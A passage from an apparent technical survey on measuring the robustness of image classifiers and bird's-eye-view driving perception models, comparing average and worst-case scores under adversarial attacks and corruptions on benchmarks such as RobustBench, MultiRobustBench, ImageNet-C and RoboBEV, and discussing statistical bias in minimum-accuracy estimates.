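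They tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. The column of averages is calculated from their results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over three types | Lowest of the three | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 41.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Against $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Most damaging type per image | 81.0% | 48.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
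| All three types | 84.6% | 53.8% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 55.1% | 48.0% | 47.0% |

The 47.0% was a record in 2020 and is now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern in the table is still useful. All three robustness scores rank the five models in the same order, but MSD's lead over training on all three types is only 1.3 points on the average, compared with 6.4 points on union accuracy. Someone who saw only the averages would have picked the right model but might have thought the improvement too small to justify using it.

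Training on the most damaging attack type gave a worst-case (union) accuracy 5.7 points lower than training on all three types. On MNIST the order was reversed, with 42.1% for the most damaging type and 34.9% for all three, while MSD reached 58.4%. Optimizing directly for worst-case accuracy therefore does not reliably raise it, as the group DRO experiments also showed.

In the CIFAR-10 table, union accuracy is at most 4.5 points below the lowest accuracy for a single attack type. If the MSD model's failures under the three types were unrelated, its union accuracy would be about 16% instead of 47.0%. The attacks evidently defeat the model on many of the same images, including those it misclassifies even without an attack. For these models, the lowest single-type accuracy approximates the per-image worst case well.

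### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A model's score under attack also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for changes that make it misclassify an image. If the search misses one, the model looks more robust than it is. A network that Maini and colleagues trained against $\ell_1$ attacks classified 69.1% of images correctly under the kind of attack used in training. When they added two other tests with a similar limit and counted an image as correct only if the network passed all three, its accuracy fell to 7.9%.

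AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, makes this search more consistent by using a fixed set of four automated tests. *S2O* (2026) explains that three of them use full access to the model's workings and one does not. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly in all four tests. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, scores its entries this way.

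Taking a minimum here has a different purpose from taking one over corruption types. All four tests search for changes within the same limit to estimate the model's accuracy under the most damaging one. Each test can only overestimate that accuracy, so the strictest combination gives the best estimate. Averaging the four would make little sense, because adding a weak test would raise the score without making the model more robust.

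The choice of test can change a score considerably. In *S2O*, a small CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a standard defence, scored 58.7% under the simplest test, 53.8% and 51.8% under two stronger ones, and 48.6% under AutoAttack. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences and found accuracy lower than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in eight.

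AutoAttack can still miss damaging changes. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models. *RobustBench* therefore invites researchers to submit evaluations tailored to particular defences, especially where AutoAttack indicates that its score may be too high.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that RobustBench also gives models a separate score for each type of size limit, at one fixed strength. A model at the top of the $\ell_\infty$ ranking may do badly against $\ell_1$ attacks, as the first model in the CIFAR-10 table does, so researchers have to compare models across types to find out.

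### The competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues made that comparison for 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. They used nine types of attack: three that use the size limits, two that shift pixels (StAdv and elastic attacks), one that changes colours, two that alter JPEG-compressed images, and one that limits how different the altered image looks from the original. They tested each type at 20 strengths, making 181 conditions including the clean images.

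Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divide each accuracy by an estimate of the best achievable one. To get this estimate, they trained small ResNet-18 networks specifically against attack $P$ and averaged their accuracy over three runs. If a model classifies 30% of images correctly under an attack and the specially trained networks manage 60%, its competitiveness ratio is 50. The average and worst-case scores over the set $K$ of conditions are

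$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\cdot\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(f,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\cdot\min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(f,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},$$

where $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of the specially trained networks. The table shows the best three models on each score.

| Ranking | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Score | Conditions covered in training |
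|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Three size limits, extra data | 88.9% | 67.76 | 16 of 181 |
| Average, 2nd | $\ell_2$ only, extra data | 91.8% | 65.44 | 5 of 181 |
| Average, 3rd | Three size limits | 81.5% | 63.54 | 16 of 181 |
| Worst case, 1st | Limit on visible difference, with an added penalty | 72.5% | 3.30 | 21 of 181 |
| Worst case, 2nd | Limit on visible difference | 71.6% | 3.04 | 21 of 181 |
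| Worst case, 3rd | No attacks, only random changes | 72.1% | 2.47 | 1 of 181 |

The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. No single model was best on both measures, whereas one model was best on both among the first ImageNet-C networks, and the same was true among Maini and colleagues' models.

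The two scores can also respond differently to the same change in training. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for up to 200 passes through the data against attacks with a limit on visible difference, the average score generally rose with longer training while the worst-case score fell. Extra training data raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same. It raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score for networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, but improved both for networks trained against all three size limits.

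### How far the worst-case result depends on the test

The worst-case scores are low because the models' accuracy is low, not because it is divided by the accuracy of the specially trained networks. That divisor can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%. Random guessing among ten categories would score 10%, so each of the 16 models does worse than guessing in at least one condition.

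The order of the leading models is much less certain. When Dai and colleagues instead divided the lowest accuracy by the lowest accuracy achieved with special training, the same three models ranked highest, but in reverse order. The gap between 3.30 and 3.04 corresponds to at most 26 of the 10,000 test images. For practical purposes, all these models fail in their worst condition, and the ranking is of little help in choosing between them.

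When all the models' worst-case scores are near zero, a program that ignores the image can rank first. If it answered "cat" every time, it would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10, higher than those of all 16 real models. The benchmark's rules exclude such a program, but a similar effect appears in training. Dai and colleagues point out that an untrained network is essentially guessing, and even the worst attack leaves it with about 10% accuracy. As networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks learned to classify, their worst-case scores dropped quickly over the first 50 passes and then stayed roughly constant.

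Elastic attacks, which warp the image, account for much of the conflict between the two scores. In the experiment with longer training, the lowest ratio fell throughout only under elastic attacks. It generally rose under the other types, although under attacks with a limit on visible difference it began to fall after about 100 passes. None of the 16 ranked models had trained against elastic attacks, and the best averaged a ratio of only 38.48 over the 20 elastic strengths. But the lack of such training may not fully explain the results, since adding elastic attacks to the training made little difference to these trends.

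The range of attack strengths also affects the scores. Most defences had trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to about 0.03, $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, or both, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The benchmark tests changes of up to about 0.1 and 2.5 respectively. The highest strength makes up a twentieth of an attack type's contribution to the average, but it can determine the minimum by itself. Dividing by the scores of specially trained networks only partly corrects for this. If an attack were so strong that no network could do better than guess, the specially trained networks would score about 10%. A model that was fooled every time would score 0%, so its ratio would be zero even though no useful robustness was possible.

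Dai and colleagues don't report worst-case rankings that exclude elastic attacks or the highest attack strengths, so it is unknown how much either affects the 3.30. The result is good evidence that a defence with a high average can fail almost completely somewhere in the tested range. It is weaker evidence about attacks of moderate strength, which make up most of the conditions.

The benchmark's lenient minimum has the opposite effect, because it covers only attackers who use one type and one strength of attack on the whole test set. An attacker who could choose separately for each image, as in Tramèr and Boneh's maximum risk, would do at least as much damage. Dai and colleagues avoided union accuracy because a single very difficult attack can keep it low for every model, however well the model handles the other attacks.

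### Results from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still described the same nine types of attack at 20 strengths, with CIFAR-10 as the only dataset. Talluri's 2026 review of the field ranks worst-case robustness to several attacks as the most important unsolved problem.

Talluri also retested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard under several size limits. Compared with their usual scores for a single limit, the models scored 12.3 points lower on average across the limits and 23.5 points lower at the worst one. In the abstract, Talluri describes 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but that gap is 11.2 points (23.5 minus 12.3). The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its figures need confirmation. The gap appears much smaller than the one between 67.76 and 3.30, which is plausible for a test with fewer types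 and strengths of attack.

Averages remain common even in work on many types of attack. In a study of conflicts between attack types, Wang and colleagues compared six ways of further training the same CIFAR-10 network against 21 types. All six raised its average accuracy under attack from 33.5% to between 51.2% and 52.1%. The main results are all averages over groups of types, so they don't show whether the six resulting networks are vulnerable to different attacks. Because the averages are so close, each network's lowest accuracy on any attack type could have helped to choose between them.

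Wang and colleagues sensibly weighted the averages to suit the intended use. For CIFAR-10, each of the three size-limited attacks counts six times as much as each of the 18 others, so the two groups contribute equally. For a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, they gave extra weight to snow, blur and fog, because these matter for driving. They also adjusted the strengths of the semantic attacks so that the original CIFAR-10 network scored between 20% and 60% under most of them. This keeps extreme settings from dominating the results, but makes a near-total failure less likely to appear.

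### What carries over to corruptions

Without an attacker, the main reason for using the minimum score disappears. The frequency of fog depends on the place, not on how badly a model handles it, so the model's owner can try to measure it. If the owner succeeds, the weighted average is the better forecast. The minimum is still justified if the frequencies are unknown or some mistakes are unusually harmful.

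The per-image maximum carries over to corruptions less well than the minimum over types. It describes a case where every photograph happens to get the corruption type that the model handles worst on that image. The minimum over types, or worst-corruption accuracy, describes conditions that do occur, such as a foggy day when all the images have fog.

Training against one type of attack can weaken a model against another, and training on one type of image corruption can have a similar effect. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network became more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. This loss matters even when no attacker chooses the corruption that the model handles poorly.

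Comparing a model with one trained for the same condition could also be useful for corruptions. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the noise-trained network scored 57.0% under contrast changes, while the network trained with AutoAugment scored 95.3%. If the second score is used as an estimate for a network trained specifically on contrast changes, the noise-trained network has a competitiveness ratio of about 60, so most of its weakness there is avoidable. ImageNet-C's division by AlexNet's error can't show this, because AlexNet is an old model and its error doesn't measure what is achievable. The disadvantage is that the tester has to train extra models for every corruption and strength.

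Corruptions can also occur together, which tests of single types don't cover. Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing two kinds of size-limited attack did little extra harm to CIFAR-10 networks, but combining small pixel changes with rotations did more damage than either alone. By analogy, testing a model separately on fog and on sensor noise may not predict how it handles a noisy image of fog.

A good worst-case score against attacks is also a poor guide to average accuracy under corruption. Maini and colleagues tested their models on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The MSD model, which had the best union accuracy under attack (47.0%), scored 74.2% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 66.0% for a normally trained network. The model trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks scored higher, at 82.7%, although its union accuracy was only 27.5%. Maini and colleagues report only the average over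 corruptions, so either model could still do badly on a particular type, as Yin and colleagues found with fog and Mu and Gilmer found with brightened digits.

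## How the choice of corruptions and the sample size change both figures

A model's mean and minimum scores depend partly on which corruptions the test includes. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types are noise and four are blur, but only one is fog. If the three kinds of noise affect models in much the same way, the mean counts one strength or weakness three times. This repetition doesn't affect the minimum, but a single badly chosen type can make the minimum useless. Chance errors in the scores also lower the minimum on average, but not the mean.

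### Near-duplicate corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, say that two corruptions overlap if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. To measure this for corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of the same network. Copy $m_1$ gets $c_1$ on half of its training images, copy $m_2$ gets $c_2$ on half of its images, and the standard copy gets only clean images. They test all three copies on clean images and under both corruptions. The robustness score $R_c^m$ is the accuracy of network $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is then

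$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The left-hand fraction compares how much training on $c_1$ helps against $c_2$ with how much training on $c_2$ itself helps. The right-hand fraction makes the same comparison with $c_1$ and $c_2$ swapped. Two identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one doesn't help against the other.

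Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under $c_1$ and 50% under $c_2$, and each of the other networks keeps 90% under its own training corruption. If $m_1$ keeps 82% under $c_2$, it gains 32 of the possible 40 points, or 0.8. If $m_2$ keeps 70% under $c_1$, it gains 30 of the possible 50, or 0.6. The overlapping score is 0.7. The score is less reliable for a mild corruption such as brightness, because the formula divides by the improvement from training directly on that corruption, which is small.

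Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C types with two network designs and got very similar results. The three noise types overlapped strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly. This fits Yin and colleagues' explanation that robustness depends on which image frequencies a corruption alters.

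Laugros and colleagues tested whether the overlap skews the mean by separating the eight types with the most overlap (noise, blur and pixelation) from the other seven. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four more robust versions. SIN+IN trains on both ordinary images and ones with repainted textures, AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, ANT trains a second network to generate harmful noise and adds it to images, and DeepAugment passes images through another network that distorts them. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

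| Training | CE, eight overlapping types | CE, other seven types | Mean of all 15 | Mean if the eight count as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 73% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| SIN+IN | 71% | 68% | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| AugMix | 66% | 65% | 65.5% | 65.1% |
| ANT | 60% | 68% | 63.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepAugment | 59% | 63% | 60.9% | 62.5% |

All four methods improve more on the eight overlapping corruption types than on the others. ANT beats AugMix on the ordinary mean but loses to it if those eight types count as one. Counting them as one gives them too little weight, since blur and noise are different, but ANT is ahead only if they get more than a third of the total weight. ImageNet-C gives them 53%.

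Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to researchers' use of ImageNet-C as a reference when developing new methods. That may be only part of the reason, because SIN+IN, which they don't count among the methods designed for common corruptions, also improved twice as much on the overlapping types. Damage to fine texture may be easier to train against. They advise adding a new corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there.

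A second case shows that whether a training method seems to help can depend on the noise types alone. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using TrivialAugment, which applies randomly chosen transformations to the training images. They trained a second version with TrivialAugment and a mixture of random noise.

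| Training | Clean error | Average error, 19 types | Average error, 15 types without noise | Error under noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment | 20.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 55.1% |
| TrivialAugment and noise | 22.7% | 35.3% | 37.3% | 27.5% |

Training with added noise lowered the average error by 2.6 points, but the average over the corruptions other than noise rose by 4.1 points. Some of that rise reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the error on clean images also rose. The benchmark gives noise a weight of 4/19, or 21%. If noise makes up less than about 13% of the corrupted images in practice, the network trained without noise has the lower expected error.

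### Corruptions that destroy the image

Adding a corruption similar to one already in the set hardly changes the minimum accuracy, because the model scores almost the same on both. But adding a corruption that erases the image makes the minimum uninformative.

Suppose the tester of models A and B adds a 16th corruption type that turns every image plain grey, and the images come from ten equally common categories. Neither model can do better than guessing, so each scores 10% on the new type. Their minimums, which were 80% and 20%, are now both 10%. Their means fall from 80% to 75.6% and from 80.7% to 76.3%, so the gap between the means barely changes.

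One remedy is to stop increasing a corruption's strength once most people can no longer name the object. For *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) had 7,718 people sort photographs into 16 categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second. As a corruption grew stronger, people's accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly after a turning point, which differed between dissimilar corruptions. A tester could end each corruption's range at its turning point.

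A limit of this kind has drawbacks. Three of the 21 models in the study were more accurate than people on the noisiest images, and the limit would hide that. People might also recognise more if they could look for longer. If fog sometimes gets too thick for anyone to see a pedestrian, the owner of a camera system needs to know that the system fails then, even if the result doesn't help in choosing a model.

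Shen and colleagues instead test the full range, from the original image to complete distortion, and compare models with people. They measure damage with visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. The damage is $v = \max(0,\,1-\text{VIF})$, which runs from 0 to 1. They apply each corruption at random strengths, work out the accuracy at each level of damage and fit a smooth curve $s(v)$. The area under this curve is the model's average accuracy over all levels. With $h(v)$ as the same curve for people, their human-relative score is

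$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max\left(0,\; h(v)-s(v)\right)dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}.$$

A human-relative score of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of damage. Misclassifying a plain grey image barely lowers a model's score, because people can't recognise the image either. On glass blur, a standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 46.8% and a human-relative score of 0.57, which means that many of its errors were on images that people could still recognise.

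The continuous test also shows how much results depend on a benchmark's fixed severities. For the nine ImageNet-C corruption types in the study, the five severities covered between 33% and 59% of the range of damage. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise had almost no images in the milder half of that range. Two networks trained with NoisyMix had nearly the same accuracy on this noise, but one was better over the full range. Two networks trained on repainted textures reversed their ranking between the two tests.

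Weighting every level of damage equally is still a choice, and Shen and colleagues note that heavy snow might need more weight when testing a system for the Arctic. Their measure of damage also works only for changes to pixel values, so it excludes geometric changes such as elastic distortion.

In their results, people's accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and across five kinds of blur. But most networks came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. Two corruptions that affect people's accuracy similarly can therefore test different things in a network, so testers should use networks' results to check whether corruptions duplicate each other.

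### Corruptions missing from the test

Neither the mean nor the minimum covers corruptions that the tester left out. Laugros and colleagues found that two simple corruptions, a plain border around the image and a plain square over part of it, don't overlap with any ImageNet-C type. DeepAugment had the best mean in the table above, but its CE was 60% with the border and 72% with the square, compared with 53% and 63% for the standard network. SIN+IN and ANT also did worse than the standard network on both.

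Mintun, Kirillov and Xie studied the problem more systematically in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They suspected that training methods did well on ImageNet-C because their transformations were similar to its corruptions, even when the methods followed the rule against using the corruptions themselves. For example, laying shifted copies of an image over one another produces something like motion blur.

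To measure similarity, they ran images through a trained network before and after a transformation and averaged the change in the network's last hidden layer. This gives each transformation $t$ a list of numbers $f(t)$. They define the distance between a training method and a corruption $c$ as

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}\left[f(c)\right]\right\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the transformations that the method uses. Taking the minimum makes sense because a network can learn from rare examples, so a few similar training images are enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, meaning that networks trained on more similar images usually made fewer mistakes.

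Mintun and colleagues then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same average error on these ten as on ImageNet-C. The gains in the table are reductions in error compared with that network.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain, ImageNet-C (points) | Gain, new set (points) |
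|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its gain. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all of its gain. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but was four points behind on the new set. Five other models that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent loss, with changes in error between −3.4 and +1.1 points, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

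The minimum also differs between the two sets. On the new set, the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 15.3% under a pattern of concentric waves, while Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 scored about 23% on its worst ImageNet-C type. AutoAugment's average on the new set was two points better than the ordinarily trained network's, but its accuracy under the waves was lower, at 13.5%.

Concentric waves are rarer than fog, so these losses don't predict how a particular camera system will perform. The new averages also depend on which corruption types are in the set. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. The results do show that a gain on ImageNet-C is mainly evidence about performance on corruptions similar to those in the benchmark or in training. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing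 a method on one set of corruption types and running the final test on a dissimilar set.

### How chance lowers the minimum

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% under each of 15 types, and a tester uses 500 different images for each. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{500}} = 0.0205,$$

or about 2 points. By luck, some of the 15 results will be above 70% and others below, and the minimum is always the unluckiest. The lowest of 15 independent results with bell-shaped errors is on average 1.74 standard errors below the true value. The expected minimum is therefore 70 − 1.74 × 2.05, or about 66.4%, even though the model has no weak type. The expected mean is still 70%, with a standard error of only about half a point.

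On average, the measured minimum is never higher than the true minimum, because it can't exceed the measured accuracy on the corruption type where the model is truly weakest, and that measurement is right on average. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves the equivalent result for a maximum, which chance biases upwards.

The bias is largest for models that do equally well under every corruption type, so it can rank models in the wrong order. Model A, which scores 80% under every type, has an expected minimum of 76.9% when the tester uses 500 different images for each type. Model C from the earlier example has an expected minimum of 79%, because its one weak type, at 79%, is almost certain to score lowest. C would usually appear to have the better minimum, although A's true minimum is one point higher.

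More conditions make the bias worse. With 133 conditions instead of 15, the expected minimum in the 70% example would be about 64.7%.

Researchers who compare a model's accuracy across groups of people have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of the gap between groups overstate the true gap, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups they give an exact formula:

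$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}.$$

In the 70% example, the measured accuracies would have an expected variance of 4.2 squared points, all from chance. Subtracting an estimate of the chance variance helps a tester judge whether accuracy differs between corruption types at all, but it doesn't correct the minimum. On a real dataset, Lum and colleagues found that differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after their correction.

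### Why shared images help

Most corruption benchmarks apply every type to the same photographs, which reduces the bias. If a sample happens to contain many difficult photographs, accuracy falls under all 15 types together. Only the part of the chance error that differs between types can make one of them look worse than the others. If the results of any two types have a correlation of $\rho$, and the true accuracy is $p$ under every type, the expected minimum over 15 types is about

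$$p - 1.74\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs. With a correlation of 0.5 and 500 photographs, the expected minimum in the 70% example rises from 66.4% to 67.5%. But the mean becomes less precise. Its standard error grows from 0.5 to 1.5 points, because the errors no longer cancel out as well.

On ImageNet-C, the bias from sampling noise in the worst-case score is negligible. Each condition has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 70% accuracy is 0.2 points. Even if each corruption type were tested on different images, the bias would be under 0.4 points, while a model's accuracy often differs by tens of points between types.

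The bias can matter on a set of several hundred images, such as the roughly 324 scored questions that VLM-RobustBench takes from MMMU-Pro. At high severity, 7.3% of answers switched, which gives each accuracy drop a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the drops in the 133 conditions were independent and all had this error, the largest would be about 4 points by chance alone. The effect of chance is probably smaller, because the conditions share the same questions and mild corruptions switch fewer answers. Chance could still account for a noticeable part of the 7- to 10-point worst-case drops on MMMU-Pro, but it can't explain the 30-point drops on MMBench.

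### Correcting the minimum

The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate the uncertainty of a minimum. The tester resamples the test photographs with replacement, computes the accuracy under each type of corruption and records the lowest. Repeating this many times gives a range of minimums. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,000 samples in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, for models that predict outcomes for hospital patients. For images, the tester should draw each photograph together with all its corrupted copies, so that each sample preserves the correlation between types.

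The uncertainty can be too large to tell which group has the worst score. One of Pfohl and colleagues' models predicts deaths in hospital, and its score is how often it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The score was 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest patients, the lowest of any age group. The 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 0.80 for the youngest, but only from 0.70 to 0.75 for the oldest. The interval was wider for the youngest because few young patients die in hospital, so the test data included only about 40 such deaths.

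The bootstrap, however, adds to the downward bias, because each new sample contains the chance errors of the original test as well as new ones from the redrawing. In the 70% example with independent images, the bootstrap minimums would average about 65.0%, further below the true value than the original 66.4%. A common correction adds the difference of about 1.5 points to the measured minimum, which gives 67.9% and removes only about two-fifths of the bias. Lum and colleagues found the same problem with measures of group differences, where ordinary bootstrap intervals missed the true value much more often than they should.

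Simultaneous intervals are better suited to a safety claim. If a tester calculates a separate 95% lower limit for each of 15 independent types, the chance that all 15 limits are correct is only 46%. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to find limits that hold for all groups at once. For types with equal numbers of images, a simple version of their method works as follows:

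1. Draw a new sample of photographs and work out the accuracy under every type.
2. Subtract the original accuracy of each type and record the largest difference.
3. Repeat many times and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences stay below.
4. Subtract that value from every original accuracy.

With 95% confidence, the true minimum is then at least as high as the lowest of these limits. In the 70% example, the method would subtract about 5.5 points, so a measured minimum of 66.4% would support the claim that the true minimum is at least 61%. The margin could be smaller if the corruptions shared images. For groups of different sizes, Cherian and Candès rescale the differences, because the smallest groups would otherwise make the limits too wide to be useful. In one example, they calculated valid limits for 1,275 overlapping groups from 4,000 data points.

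In another correction, the tester finds the worst corruption type on one half of the photographs, measures the model's accuracy on that type using the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes this method for estimating maximums and credits the splitting idea to Van Hasselt. All copies of a photograph must stay in the same half, or the halves will share chance errors.

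In the 70% example, this estimate is right on average, because every type has a true accuracy of 70%. But if the types differ in true accuracy, the tester will sometimes pick one that isn't the weakest, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. The plain minimum is too low on average, so reporting both gives a rough idea of where the true minimum lies. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* warns that the accuracy of such methods depends heavily on the setting and that no way of splitting the data is always best.

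A tester can also estimate the average loss over the worst share of the data, called the conditional value at risk, instead of the loss on the single worst type of corruption. Li and colleagues use part of the test data to train a second model that predicts the loss from known attributes, which for images could be the severity or the time of day. They then use this model to find the part of the remaining data with the highest predicted loss, such as the top fifth. To estimate the loss there, they average the predictions and correct for errors by adding the average difference between the actual and predicted losses. They prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, even if the predictions improve more slowly.

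## Driving perception tested in simulated bad weather and sensor faults

An image classifier only has to name what is in a photograph, but a self-driving car must also estimate each object's position, size and speed. Many driving perception systems do this by combining several camera views into a single overhead map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. On this map, a detection model draws a three-dimensional box around each road user, and a segmentation model labels each patch of ground as, for example, vehicle or empty space.

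### How perception scores differ from accuracy

Most tests score detection models by average precision rather than the share of correct answers, because a model can miss an object, report one that isn't there or put a box in the wrong place. The tester ranks the detections by the model's confidence and works down the list, tracking the share of reported objects that are real (precision) as the share of real objects found (recall) grows. Average precision is the mean precision across recall levels, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that score across object types.

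Tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives with six cameras per car, usually report the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). It combines mAP with five measures of how accurate the correct detections are, as the survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. These measures are the average errors $e_1$ to $e_5$ in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

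$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(1-\min(1,e_k)\right)\right]$$

DETR3D, a standard camera-based model, has an mAP of 0.3468, and its five accuracy terms add up to 2.49. Its NDS is therefore (5 × 0.3468 + 2.49) / 10, or 42.2%.

Half of the NDS depends only on objects that the model finds, so a model that misses nearly everything can still score well above zero. NDS also isn't an average over images, so a model's score on a mixture of foggy and snowy images may differ from the weighted average of its scores on each type. Break-even frequencies are therefore only approximate here.

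### Close averages, different weak spots

The main robustness benchmark for these models is RoboBEV. Its first version, *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023), reports averages for corruptions and worst cases for attacks, as is usual. The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), tests 30 camera-based models, 26 of them detectors, under eight corruptions at three severities. Two of the corruptions are sensor faults. "Camera crash" removes the images from two, four or five of the six cameras for the whole drive, and "frame lost" drops images from random cameras at each moment.

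Xie and colleagues calculate mCE as in ImageNet-C, but use 1 − NDS as the error and DETR3D as the reference model. They also report a resilience rate, which is the share of its clean score that a model keeps under corruption $c$, averaged over the severities:

$$\text{RR}_c = \frac{\text{NDS}_{1,c}+\text{NDS}_{2,c}+\text{NDS}_{3,c}}{3\times\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

SOLOFusion, which combines many earlier frames with the current one, has almost the same mean resilience rate as the version of PETR that uses the VoVNet image network. Each value in the last two columns of the table is a resilience rate multiplied by the model's clean NDS.

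| Condition | PETR: resilience | SOLOFusion: resilience | PETR: NDS | SOLOFusion: NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 45.5% | 53.8% |
| Camera crash | 64.3% | 70.7% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Frame lost | 61.4% | 64.4% | 27.9% | 34.6% |
| Fewer colours | 65.2% | 75.4% | 29.7% | 40.6% |
| Motion blur | 54.7% | 67.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Brightness | 84.8% | 80.5% | 38.6% | 43.3% |
| Darkness | 50.7% | 48.8% | 23.1% | 26.3% |
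| Fog | 81.4% | 83.3% | 37.0% | 44.8% |
| Snow | 57.9% | 25.6% | 26.3% | 13.8% |
| Mean of the eight | 65.0% | 64.5% | 29.6% | 34.7% |

PETR keeps about half of its clean score in darkness, its worst condition, while SOLOFusion keeps only a quarter in snow, its worst. By NDS, SOLOFusion is better in every condition except snow, so this is another case of the conflict between A and B. If the other seven corruptions are equally common, PETR becomes the better choice once snow makes up about 38% of the corrupted images. That much snow is unlikely over a year in most places but plausible for a winter service in a snowy region.

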